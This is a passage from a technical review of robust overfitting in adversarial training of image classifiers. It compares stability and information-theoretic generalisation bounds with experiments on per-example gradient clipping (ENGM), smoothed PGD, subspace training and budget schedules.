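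Xing, Song and Cheng applied the result to adversarial training in 2021. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that the resulting bound is the same for every perturbation budget ε, so it stays large even as ε approaches zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training.

Their own bound uses the inequality that Liu and colleagues derived for gradient jumps. On a shared example, the gradients of the two runs differ by at most $C_\theta\delta_t+J$, where $J=2\epsilon C_x$ is the largest possible jump and $C_x$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. (The 2022 paper writes η for $J$ and $L_z$ for $C_x$.) When the loss is convex and the learning rate is at most $1/C_\theta$, a shared example pushes the runs apart by at most $\eta_tJ$. Adding this to the effect of the differing example gives

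$$\text{gap}\le L\Big(J+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

For $L=C_x=1$, $\epsilon=8/255$ and $n=50{,}000$, the jump term $J$ is about 0.063, roughly 1,570 times as large as $2L/n$, which is 0.00004. More data does not shrink $J$. The constants are only illustrative, since $C_x$ could be far from 1 for a deep network and may not be finite if the network uses ReLU activations.

The bound offers an explanation of robust overfitting. Longer training reduces the optimisation error but lets the two runs drift further apart, so there is a best training time. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, this time is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{LJ+2L^2/n}$. With the constants above, it is about 40 times as long for ordinary training as for adversarial training. Averaging the parameters over the run halves the bound on the generalisation gap.

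To match the theory, the experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained at a constant learning rate of 0.01, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy fell faster with larger budgets. The decline was close to linear in the number of updates for small budgets and closer to a square root for large ones. The paper does not explain this difference.

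Combining the two bounds would produce a similar pattern. The jump bound grows with $T$ and the older one with $\sqrt T$, and they cross at $T=(2L/J)^2$. With the same constants, they cross after about 65,000 updates for a budget of 1/255, but after only 1,000 for 8/255. After that, the older bound, which does not depend on the budget, is tighter. The 2022 bound therefore adds little at the usual budget unless $C_x$ is much smaller than $L$. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but any explanation in which stronger attacks make training harder would also predict faster overfitting at larger budgets.

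In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) extended the bound to several agents that train on separate data and exchange parameters with their neighbours, and tested it in a convex setting. Ten agents with ten examples each trained a logistic regression with 200 inputs. The robust gap grew with both the budget and the number of updates, consistent with the bound. It was also larger for isolated agents than for fully connected ones, although the bound is the same for both.

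### How variance can enter a bound

The bounds so far depend on the largest gradient norm and on jumps, but not on gradient variance, the average norm μ, or any other average over the training images. The growth in μ that Dabouei and colleagues measured does not imply a larger bound, because $L$ may not have grown with it.

Variance disappears from the argument in step 3, which allows the two differing examples to have gradients of length $L$ in opposite directions. For two examples drawn at random, the expected squared distance between their gradients is only $2\sigma^2$. Suppose that SGD goes through the data once and that the loss is convex and smooth. The runs are then identical until the differing example appears, at parameters that do not depend on it, so the expected push is at most $\sqrt2\,\eta_t\sigma$ instead of $2\eta_tL$. This gives

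$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\sqrt2\,L\sigma}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

From the second pass onwards, the parameters already depend on the example, and the calculation no longer holds.

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, derived a bound of this kind for the adversarial loss, again for a single pass. They average over possible training sets instead of taking the worst one. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate, their result is

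$$\text{gap}\le LJ\eta T+\frac{2L\eta T}{n}\Big((1+\sqrt2)\,\sigma+2\sqrt{JL}\Big)+\frac{4L\sqrt{\eta rT}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the difference between the adversarial risk at the start and the lowest possible one. Variance therefore does appear in an adversarial bound, but only in a term divided by $n$.

In Dabouei's measurements, σ rose from 10.9 in ordinary training to 13.6 at a budget of 8/255. With $L=20$, $C_x=1$ and $n=50{,}000$, this raises the variance term per unit of $\eta T$ from 0.021 to 0.026, while the jump term rises from 0 to 1.25. The extra variance would matter only if the jumps were hundreds of times smaller. Wang and colleagues also have a bound for non-convex losses, which contains the variance and the curvature at the initial parameters. They mainly wanted to include information about the data distribution, which earlier stability bounds for adversarial training lacked.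 They can also use their bounds to explain why some attacks that tamper with training data shrink the gap.

### Information about the training set

Variance has a larger role in another family of bounds, which use mutual information to measure how much one can learn about the training set from the final parameters. If one can learn little, the network cannot have fitted the peculiarities of its training images. When the mutual information is $I$, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2R^2I/n}$, where $R$ measures how widely the loss can vary.

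For SGD, $I$ is hard to limit directly. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add random noise of variance $s_t^2$ to each update, but only in the proof, so the actual training stays the same. The noise hides small differences between gradients, whereas large differences still reveal which images SGD used. Up to a constant factor, their bound is

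$$\text{gap}\lesssim R\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t^2}{s_t^2}\,(\Gamma_t+V_t)}+F.$$

$V_t$ is the variance of the mini-batch gradient, roughly $\sigma^2/B$. $\Gamma_t$ measures how much the average gradient changes when the noise moves the parameters, and $F$ measures the difference between the noise's effects on the training loss and the test loss at the end of training. More noise shrinks the first part of the bound but can increase $F$, so the bound is small when gradients vary little and the final solution is flat. The bound does not assume that the loss is convex, or that the gradient norm has an upper limit, which is hard to guarantee for a deep network.

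Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed $\Gamma_t$ and found the best noise level. For a loss with second derivatives, and provided that noise in the final parameters does not lower the expected loss on new data, they obtain

$$\text{gap}\le\frac32\Big(\frac{R^2T}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}\,H]\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2V_t\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the final parameters, the matrix of second derivatives. Their $V_t$ measures the spread around a slightly different average, but the two versions nearly coincide close to a minimum.

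Of these results, this one comes closest to the claim that gradient variance widens the gap. However, the bound grows only with the cube root of the variance, so the 57 per cent increase in variance that Dabouei and colleagues measured would raise the bound by 16 per cent if nothing else changed.

Wang and Mao also tracked the variance during ordinary training. It fell, rose and then fell again. The network seemed to stop learning general patterns and start memorising at the low point before the rise, and clipping gradients from then on reduced the memorisation. This gives some support to the third premise, although the variance may have risen only because the remaining errors came from unusual images.

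Both information-theoretic papers analyse ordinary training. The closed formula does not carry over directly to the adversarial loss, because it needs second derivatives. In the version by Neu and colleagues, jumps would enlarge $\Gamma_t$, so the two effects would add under the square root. Even for ordinary training, the bounds improve with larger batches, which reduce $V_t$, whereas in practice larger batches often generalise worse. Neu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and add that their analysis does not explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalise well.

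### The sign function in PGD

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, show that the derivation of the 2022 bound never uses the worst case, although the bound treats the jump as a property of the worst-case loss. Any two perturbed copies of an image are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so $J=2\epsilon C_x$ holds for every rule for choosing perturbations within the budget. The bound is therefore the same for all such rules, although some lead to much larger generalisation gaps than others.

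They replace $J$ with a quantity they call expansiveness, $q$, which measures how far the perturbed image moves when the parameters change:

$$q=\sup\frac{\|\pi(x;\theta)-\pi(x;\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|},$$

where $\pi(x;\theta)$ is the perturbed version of image $x$ at parameters θ, and the supremum covers all images and all pairs of parameters more than a small distance apart. On a shared example, the perturbed images of the two runs then differ by at most $q\delta_t$. The extra push is proportional to the distance that already exists, and this distance starts with an event of probability $1/n$. For a convex loss, the distance after $T$ updates satisfies

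$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_T]\le\frac{2L}{nC_\theta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(1+\frac{qC_x}{C_\theta}\Big)^t.$$

The bound now shrinks as the dataset grows, but it increases exponentially with the number of updates. Even if $qC_x/C_\theta$ is only 0.01, the bound after 1,000 updates is about 2,100 times as large as it would be with $q=0$. For non-convex losses, the base of the exponential is at least 2, so on CIFAR-10 the growth cancels the factor $1/n$ within 16 updates.

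The sign function in PGD makes $q$ very large. If the input gradient at one pixel changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the attack step at that pixel reverses at full size. A tiny change in the parameters can therefore move the perturbed image a long way. When the evaluation also uses sign-based PGD, the bound on the gap approaches a constant proportional to $2\epsilon\sqrt d$ as the amount of data grows, instead of going to zero. Here $d$ is the number of input values, and for CIFAR-10 $2\epsilon\sqrt d$ is about 3.5.

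To test the idea, Tian and Mao replaced the sign with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma x)$, which approaches the sign as γ grows. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with γ between 1 and 100,000. Smaller values of γ gave smaller generalisation gaps, whether they measured error on clean images, under the smooth attack or under ordinary PGD. Test error rose after the first learning-rate cut with γ = 100,000, as in normal PGD-AT, but not with γ = 10. The trend with γ was similar on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

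Smoothing also weakens the attack, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the input gradient at a pixel is 0.001. With γ = 10, each of the ten steps moves the pixel by only a hundredth of the usual 2/255, and all ten together use only a fortieth of the perturbation budget. Training with a small γ may thus resemble training with a much smaller ε, which also narrows the gap. Consistent with this, networks trained with the smooth attack, and those trained with the raw gradient in place of its sign, remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images. A cleaner experiment would keep the perturbation size constant and change only how smoothly the perturbations depend on the parameters.

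A second experiment provides a partial test by varying the norm that measures the step's length. The sign step is the steepest ascent step under the maximum norm, and other $p$-norms give other steps. For $p=2$, the attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, and for $p=1$ it changes only the input value with the largest gradient. Tian and Mao adjusted the step sizes so that the permitted regions had equal volume. Nearly all attacks with $p\ge1.3$ led to generalisation gaps of more than 30 percentage points, and the gap tended to grow with $p$. Test error rose late in training for $p=2$ and $p=6$ but not for $p=1$.

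Robust overfitting does not require the sign function, since it also occurs with the $p=2$ attack, which does not use it. Tian and Mao argue that dividing by the gradient's length causes a milder version of the same sensitivity. The only attack that did not lead to overfitting used $p=1$ and was again very weak, because its ten steps can change at most ten of the 3,072 input values. Tian and Mao also concede that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalisation.

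### Comparing the bounds with real training

All these bounds are very loose upper limits on the gap. With $L=C_x=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the jump bound exceeds the loss of random guessing after about 370 updates, which is less than one epoch. Realistic gradient norms make it even looser. The variance measured at 8/255 implies that some gradients have a norm of at least 13.6, and with this value for $L$, even the bound without jumps reaches about 30 over the usual schedule. Bounds this large can be informative only if they rise and fall with the gap.

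The bounds do not track the generalisation gap when the learning rate changes. In the usual schedule, the learning rates of the first 100 epochs add up to 3,900 and those of the next 50 to only 195, so the jump bound grows by 5 per cent just as robust overfitting sets in. The product $LJ$ would have to become 20 times as large after the cut for the later period to contribute as much as the earlier one. The information-theoretic bound has the same problem because it contains the square of the learning rate. Even if the variance doubled after the cut, the sum in Wang and Mao's formula would grow by only 1 per cent over these 50 epochs. The longer training time would add about 15 per cent to the bound, and any further increase would have to come from the curvature. The jump bound does grow steadily at a constant learning rate, the setting in which Xiao and colleagues tested it.

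The jump bound also gives the wrong prediction for larger datasets. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, doubling the dataset doubles the number of updates and therefore the jump term. If the number of updates is fixed instead, the jump term stays the same, but the actual gap would vanish with enough data, because SGD would use only a small fraction of the training images and the average loss on the training set would almost equal the loss on new images. The jump term doesn't shrink because the proof adds a possible jump at every update, including those before the runs first diverge.

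In practice, more data does shrink the robust gap, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* when they added images with automatically generated labels. Their main aim was to design a training algorithm whose bound has no jump term. The algorithm adds a penalty $\frac p2\|\theta-u\|^2$ to the average adversarial loss, where $u$ is a second set of parameters that slowly follows $\theta$. If $p$ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single minimum for each $u$, and replacing one training example shifts that minimum by a distance proportional to $1/n$, whether or not the gradients jump. The guarantee requires SGD to come close to this minimum each time and assumes a limit on how non-convex the loss is.

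On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the new algorithm stopped the late fall in robust test accuracy. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had the following robust accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Training algorithm | PGD-AT (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| SGD with extra data | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| New algorithm | 51.66 | 55.23 |
| New algorithm with extra data | 59.14 | 62.76 |

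The new algorithm raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 3.3 points, and extra data raised it by about 7.5 points in every comparison. If the jump term accounts for the whole benefit of the algorithm, it explains robust overfitting much better than it explains a gap of several tens of points. It may account for only part of the benefit, because the parameters $u$ are a running average of θ, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary weight averaging, which has no such guarantee, reaches comparable robust accuracy.

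Another result suggests that a large gap can arise without jumps during training. Tian (2025) reports it in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work on the sign function. Tian took the perturbed images that a network produced at different stages of adversarial training and used standard training to fit new networks to them. The perturbed images became harder to learn from as adversarial training went on, and the new networks' generalisation error tracked the original network's robust gap. The perturbations were fixed, so the worst-case input could not switch while a new network trained. Tian connects the growing difficulty to the attack's increasing local dispersion, meaning that similar images receive increasingly different perturbations. Any effect that jumps had on the original network carries over to the new networks through the perturbed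 images, but the new networks' own gap must come from those images.

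## Experiments that limit the gradients during training

Stability bounds are too loose to show whether large or variable gradients widen the generalisation gap in practice. A more direct test is to limit the gradients during training and see whether the network generalises better. Dabouei and colleagues ran this test in 2022, and their comparison of optimizers is still the main experimental evidence for the gradient explanation.

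### Clipping the gradient of each image

Their optimizer, ENGM, is momentum SGD with per-example clipping. Its full update is

$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\min\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\|g_i\|},\,1\Big),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,v_{t+1}.$$

With α = 5, a gradient of length 20 gets a weight of 0.25, which shortens it to 5, while a gradient of length 2 stays as it is. If α is very large, every weight is 1 and ENGM is ordinary momentum SGD.

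No clipped gradient $w_ig_i$ is longer than α, so the average length is at most α too, and the variance is at most α²:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_ig_i\|^2-\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_ig_i\Big\|^2\le\alpha^2.$$

Since ENGM caps norm and variance together, it cannot show which of the two matters.

### Estimating the lengths from input gradients

Exact clipping is slow because it needs the length of every image's own gradient, and so a separate backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) for each image. The cheaper versions of ENGM exploit the correlation between parameter gradients and input gradients. One extra backward pass gives the input gradients of the whole batch, and a linear formula converts their lengths:

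$$\|\nabla_\theta L_i\|\approx\gamma_1\|\nabla_x L_i\|+\gamma_0.$$

The algorithm computes each image's weight from this estimate, multiplies the image's loss by that weight and runs ordinary momentum SGD on the weighted losses. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales its gradient equally, so the result is approximately ENGM.

The A-ENGM version re-estimates $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ by linear regression on one batch every τ updates and smooths the estimates with a running average. With τ = 50 and batches of 128, this adds about 3.6 backward passes to the average update instead of 128. N-ENGM sets $\gamma_0$ to zero and absorbs $\gamma_1$ into the threshold, so it needs only one extra pass. Its best threshold was 0.5, compared with 5 for exact ENGM, which suggests that parameter gradients were about ten times as long as input gradients.

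For thresholds from 0.1 to 3, the average error in the estimated weights stayed below 10 per cent throughout training. (The paper prints the estimated weight with a maximum in place of the minimum. Taken literally, this would lengthen short gradients and leave long ones alone, so it is surely a misprint.)

### The comparison of optimizers

Dabouei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at 8/255 for 120 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. They used 1,000 held-out images to choose the best checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

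Besides ENGM and momentum SGD, they tested three other ways of limiting gradients. Batch clipping scales down the average gradient of a mini-batch if its norm exceeds 25. Normalised SGD (SNGM) divides that average gradient by its norm. Fixed-length normalisation (F-ENGM) gives every per-example gradient the same norm, so it shrinks large gradients and enlarges small ones.

| Optimizer | Seconds per update | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy, best (%) | PGD accuracy, last (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Relative robust overfitting (%) |
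|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 0.60 | 84.70 | 50.87 | 44.15 | 46.77 | 13.2 |
| Batch clipping | 0.61 | 83.98 | 51.88 | 46.62 | 47.59 | 10.1 |
| Normalised SGD | 0.63 | 83.73 | 51.95 | 46.80 | 47.75 | 9.9 |
| Fixed-length normalisation | 5.05 | 82.91 | 50.05 | 44.04 | 46.54 | 12.0 |
| N-ENGM | 0.75 | 84.36 | 52.19 | 48.79 | 48.06 | 6.5 |
| A-ENGM | 0.83 | 83.61 | 52.46 | 49.75 | 48.46 | 5.1 |
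| ENGM | 5.06 | 83.44 | 53.04 | 52.76 | 49.24 | 3.9 |

ENGM had the highest robust accuracy on every measure. Under AutoAttack it scored 2.47 points higher than momentum SGD, though its clean accuracy was 1.26 points lower. The AutoAttack figures must come from the best checkpoints, because momentum SGD's AutoAttack score is higher than its last-checkpoint score under PGD, a weaker attack. Early stopping therefore cannot explain ENGM's gain. This matters because Rice and colleagues had found that early stopping alone could match almost all the progress that newer training methods had made over PGD-AT.

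The overfitting figure given for ENGM, 3.9 per cent, does not match its accuracies. The fall from 53.04 to 52.76 per cent is 0.5 per cent of the best accuracy, whereas the other six rows agree with the formula to within 0.1. A figure of 3.9 per cent would require a last accuracy of about 50.97. This is more likely to be correct than 52.76, because the preprint repeats the 3.9 in a second table and uses it to calculate a reduction of 9.3 points.

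ENGM overfits least in either case, but it may still lose about two points of robust accuracy by the end of training. The versions that need less compute lost 2.7 and 3.4 points between their best and last checkpoints. For these versions at least, Dabouei and colleagues go too far when they write that robust accuracy does not deteriorate after the learning-rate cut with ENGM or its variants.

Batch clipping at a threshold of 25 raised robust accuracy by about a point and cut overfitting by a quarter, which is puzzling because the threshold should seldom take effect. The gradient of a batch cannot be longer than the average length of the gradients in it, and that average was about 10 over a whole run at this budget. Perhaps a few exceptionally long batch gradients cause much of the overfitting and loss of robust accuracy. Some of the difference may also be chance, which is hard to judge because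 the comparison gives no spread across the three runs.

### Other datasets and TRADES

ENGM also improved on momentum SGD with TRADES, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. Each pair of figures in the table below lists momentum SGD first and ENGM second. The last column converts relative overfitting into percentage points.

| Dataset | Training method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Relative robust overfitting (%) | Fall in points |
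|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 46.77 → 49.24 | 13.2 → 3.9 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 47.85 → 50.07 | 5.9 → 3.0 | 3.0 → 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 24.45 → 26.60 | 20.9 → 7.4 | 5.5 → 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.93 → 29.20 | 10.6 → 7.1 | 3.1 → 2.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-AT | 6.92 → 8.54 | 26.4 → 10.1 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 10.95 → 12.65 | 14.8 → 8.7 | 2.1 → 1.5 |

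The relative measure exaggerates the benefit where accuracy is low. On Tiny ImageNet with PGD-AT, it fell by 16 percentage points, but the drop in robust accuracy itself was only 0.8 points smaller. Clean accuracy in that experiment fell from 35.71 to 29.78 per cent.

ENGM's gain under AutoAttack was about two points even with TRADES, where there was less overfitting to remove. Clipping therefore seems to help before the late decline begins, which a theory of robust overfitting alone would not explain.

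Dabouei and colleagues describe these runs as 200 epochs long, but the CIFAR-10 figures for PGD-AT are identical to those from the 120-epoch comparison, so the schedules are not quite clear. This uncertainty makes comparisons between PGD-AT and TRADES less reliable than comparisons between the two optimizers.

### The effect of the budget

If large and variable gradients are the problem, ENGM should help more at larger perturbation budgets. Dabouei and colleagues tested this by measuring the average distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. A larger distance means a more robust network. The last two columns show the gradient norm and variance divided by their values in ordinary training.

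| ε (in 255ths) | Distance, momentum SGD | Distance, ENGM | Difference (%) | Relative norm μ | Relative variance σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.42 | +2 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | +7 | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 1.08 | +16 | 1.82 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 1.35 | +17 | 2.36 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.49 | +20 | 3.34 | 2.15 |

As predicted, ENGM was worse than momentum SGD in ordinary training and improved relative to it as the perturbation budget grew. But its advantage does not follow the gradient variance closely. From 0 to 4/255, ENGM went from 9 per cent worse to 7 per cent better, although the variance rose by only 3 per cent. From 6/255 to 10/255, the variance rose by 79 per cent, but the advantage grew by only four points. The gradient norm fits the first half of the table better than the variance does.

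A fixed threshold also has more effect when gradients are longer. At α = 5, the average gradient in ordinary training is below the threshold, whereas at a budget of 10/255 the average is nearly three times the threshold. Any side effect of clipping would therefore also grow with the budget.

### The choice of threshold

Dabouei and colleagues varied the threshold α for ENGM and N-ENGM. At large thresholds, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and overfitting all approached their values for momentum SGD. At very small thresholds, both accuracies fell and overfitting dropped sharply. They take the drop in overfitting as confirmation that gradient variance harms momentum SGD.

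That is weak evidence by itself, because a network that learns less also has less robustness to lose. Rice and colleagues saw the same effect with strong penalties on parameter size. The result at α = 5 is more convincing, because overfitting fell while robust accuracy rose. This value was tuned on the network and dataset of the main comparison, so the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are the fairer test.

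Clipping involves a similar trade-off in single-step training, although the risk there is catastrophic overfitting. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports results for three clipping thresholds on CIFAR-10, each with three random seeds. The tightest threshold, 0.02, gave a stable robust accuracy of 35 per cent, and 0.06 gave 45 per cent. At 0.10, the best run reached 48.5 per cent, but the average was 31 per cent with a standard deviation of 22, probably because one run collapsed.

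### Limiting the variance is not enough

Fixed-length normalisation is the most useful control in the comparison because it puts the same limits on gradient norm and variance as ENGM. If every gradient has length α, the average length is α and the variance is at most α². Yet this method reduced relative overfitting only from 13.2 to 12.0 per cent, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below that of momentum SGD. Limiting norm and variance is therefore not enough to prevent robust overfitting.

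Reducing the influence of hard images is not enough either. In the earlier example of a batch with 120 short gradients and eight long ones, clipping at 5 cut the hard images' share of the total length from 50 to 14 per cent. Fixed-length normalisation reduces their influence most, to 6 per cent in this example, but it barely helps.

ENGM shortens long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged, which reduces the total length in the example from 480 to 280. Fixed-length normalisation also lengthens the short gradients, so giving every gradient a length of 5 raises the total to 640. Under momentum SGD, an image's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right answer, but under fixed-length normalisation it keeps its full length. The network may then keep fitting easy images more closely, and its updates do not shrink naturally as the fit improves.

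Research on private training has met a similar difficulty. Private training limits how much a model reveals about any single training example, and its standard algorithm, DP-SGD, clips per-example gradients with the same formula as ENGM and then adds random noise. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes variants that bring all gradients close to length 1. It contrasts them with a method that avoids overemphasising small gradients, using the weight

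$$w=\frac{C}{\|g\|+r/(\|g\|+r)},$$

where $C$ is the clipping threshold and $r$ a small positive constant. As the gradient shrinks to zero, this weight approaches $C$ instead of growing without limit, so short gradients stay short.

Fixed-length normalisation is an imperfect control, however, because it also strengthens short gradients and may have used an unsuitable step size. The text of the 2022 paper gives the fixed length as α, but the formula gives a length of 1, which would make the steps a fifth of the size if the learning rate were unchanged. The poor result shows that capping norm and variance is not sufficient, but it does not show that large norm and variance are harmless.

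### Smaller steps

Clipping also lowers the effective learning rate. In the earlier simplified model, every gradient is either zero or of one fixed length, and the measurements at 8/255 imply that 54 per cent of gradients have length 18. Clipping at 5 would shorten all of these by the same factor, so ENGM would be identical to momentum SGD with a learning rate 3.7 times lower. Real gradients vary in length, so ENGM both shortens the steps and changes the relative influence of the images.

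A lower learning rate alone probably does not prevent robust overfitting, which usually starts when the learning rate falls. But smaller steps could slow overfitting once it has started, so that less occurs before epoch 120. Before the first learning rate cut, weight decay partly cancels the effect of shorter gradients by shrinking the weights. After the cut, the weights take longer than the remaining 45 epochs to adjust in this way.

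### What the results imply for the gap

The main text of the 2022 paper gives no robust accuracy on the training set, so the comparison does not measure the robust generalisation gap. At the last checkpoint, ENGM's robust test accuracy was between 6.8 and 8.6 points higher than momentum SGD's, depending on which of the paper's printed figures is wrong. ENGM's final gap must therefore have been smaller, unless its robust training accuracy was higher by at least as much. At the best checkpoint, ENGM's advantage was only 2.2 points, and the gap there could have been larger or smaller than momentum SGD's.

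### Experiments that would separate the explanations

No one appears to have published a replication of the ENGM comparison. A replication could report robust training accuracy at both checkpoints and add a few controls.

The simplest way to control for step size is to train with momentum SGD and rescale each batch gradient to the length ENGM would have given it. If the network still overfits as much as it does without rescaling, smaller steps do not explain ENGM's success. Training with ENGM for several hundred more epochs would show whether clipping prevents overfitting or only delays it.

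Another control would compute ENGM's weights and then shuffle them among the images in each batch. The average weight would stay the same, but an image's weight would no longer depend on its gradient norm. If the benefit disappeared, that would show that it depends on which images' gradients ENGM scales down.

That would still leave open whether ENGM works by limiting the gradients or by giving hard images less weight. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that images with a high adversarial loss in one architecture tended to have a high loss in another, with a rank correlation of 0.78. To separate the two explanations, researchers could therefore take each image's average weight from an ENGM run and use it as a fixed weight when training a different network. This would reduce the influence of hard images without capping any gradient. The larger-batch experiment proposed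 earlier would provide the opposite test.

The role of short gradients needs a separate test. It could follow the design of *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), which suppresses either the large-loss or the small-loss training data. An equivalent test for gradients would lengthen only the short ones and leave the long ones unclipped. If overfitting got worse, the failure of fixed-length normalisation would be little evidence about variance, because lengthening the short gradients could explain it. The result would also be relevant to a dispute described in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), in which some explanations attribute robust overfitting to large-loss data and others to small-loss data.

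### Clipping in private training

Research on differentially private training provides further evidence on clipping, including one contrary result. In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) trained 2,500 linear classifiers on MNIST without privacy noise, varying the perturbation budget and clipping threshold. Lower thresholds gave solutions where the loss curved more steeply, and these tended to have lower test accuracy.

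Their explanation concerns the size of the weights. In two-class logistic regression with a Euclidean perturbation budget $c$, they calculate that the largest curvature at the optimal weights $\theta^*$ is

$$\frac{c}{2\|\theta^*\|}.$$

Clipping keeps the weights small, which increases the curvature. A threshold that halves the length of the final weights would double it.

This does not directly contradict the ENGM results. A linear classifier has little capacity to memorise individual images, so clipping has little overfitting to prevent and may mainly slow learning. Hayes and colleagues also found that learning became difficult as the threshold approached zero, much as very small thresholds harmed ENGM. Still, their experiment shows that clipping does not help in every form of adversarial training.

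Hayes and colleagues also combined adversarial training with full private training. On MNIST, clean test accuracy for a small convolutional network fell from 99.20 per cent with adversarial training alone to 94.43 per cent with both. Adversarial training also improved robust accuracy slightly less when training was private, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10. These results cannot isolate the effect of clipping, because private training also adds noise to every update. Combining the two methods also takes a lot of computation. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), private training needs a gradient for each example, adversarial training adds perturbed copies, and each use of a copy may count against the privacy guarantee.

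Evidence from private training without adversarial examples is mixed. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) found that decision boundaries on CIFAR-10 lay closer to the images after private training, but the privately trained network was also much less accurate on clean images (70.1 per cent compared with 81.3). *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports that robustness depends strongly on the combination of clipping threshold and learning rate. Several of its experiments pair a threshold of 0.1 with a learning rate of 4, which compensates for the gradients being shortened by clipping. The ENGM comparison did not adjust the learning rate to compensate for clipping.

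The best evidence that clipping itself reduces memorisation comes from ordinary training. A membership inference attack uses differences in how a network treats training data and new data to infer whether an example was in the training set. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) found that clipping gradients at a length of 10, without adding noise, cut the attack's true positive rate from 14.37 to 3.86 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Adversarial training tends to have the opposite effect. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites an earlier study of six adversarial defences, all of which made membership attacks more successful. Running the same attacks on networks trained with ENGM would help test whether clipping also reduces memorisation in adversarial training.

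### Training in a subspace

*Subspace Adversarial Training* comes closest to an independent test of the link between gradient size and robust overfitting. During ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, the average per-example gradient norm rose abruptly as robust accuracy on held-out images fell. The paper's method limits this growth without clipping. It saves checkpoints from before overfitting begins, finds the main directions in which the parameters moved, and restarts training from the beginning using only updates in those directions. In the single-step experiments, 80 directions were enough for a network with millions of parameters.

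When training was restricted to the subspace, the gradient norm stayed low and robust overfitting almost disappeared. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 51.09 to 42.92 per cent with PGD-AT, a drop of 8.17 points, but only from 52.79 to 52.31 per cent in the subspace, a drop of 0.48. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 7.42 points with PGD-AT and 0.48 in the subspace.

Because the directions come from the period before overfitting, the restriction may also exclude the weight changes that a network needs to memorise individual images, and the small gradients could be a by-product of this. Subspace training also ran for 40 epochs at a constant learning rate, whereas the standard run lasted 200 epochs and cut the rate twice. The result strengthens the case that large gradients accompany robust overfitting, but it is weaker evidence than the ENGM comparison that they cause it.

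### Raising the perturbation budget gradually

Liu and colleagues tried to make optimisation easier by changing the attack instead of the optimizer. Their schedules start with unperturbed images and raise the perturbation budget over the course of training. For CIFAR-10, the linear version sets the budget in epoch $d$ to

$$\epsilon(d)=\min\Big(\frac{8}{255},\ \frac{16}{255}\cdot\frac{d}{200}\Big),$$

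and a second version follows a cosine curve. Both reach the full budget at epoch 100, just as the learning rate falls for the first time. Training is therefore the same as usual in the second half, when most robust overfitting occurs.

For a ResNet-18, the linear schedule lowered robust test error under PGD from 55.00 to 53.46 per cent, and the cosine schedule lowered it to 53.95. The improvements were similar under stronger attacks, and clean error hardly changed. For a VGG network, the linear schedule barely changed robust error under PGD, from 56.22 to 56.09 per cent, but lowered clean error from 28.25 to 23.56.

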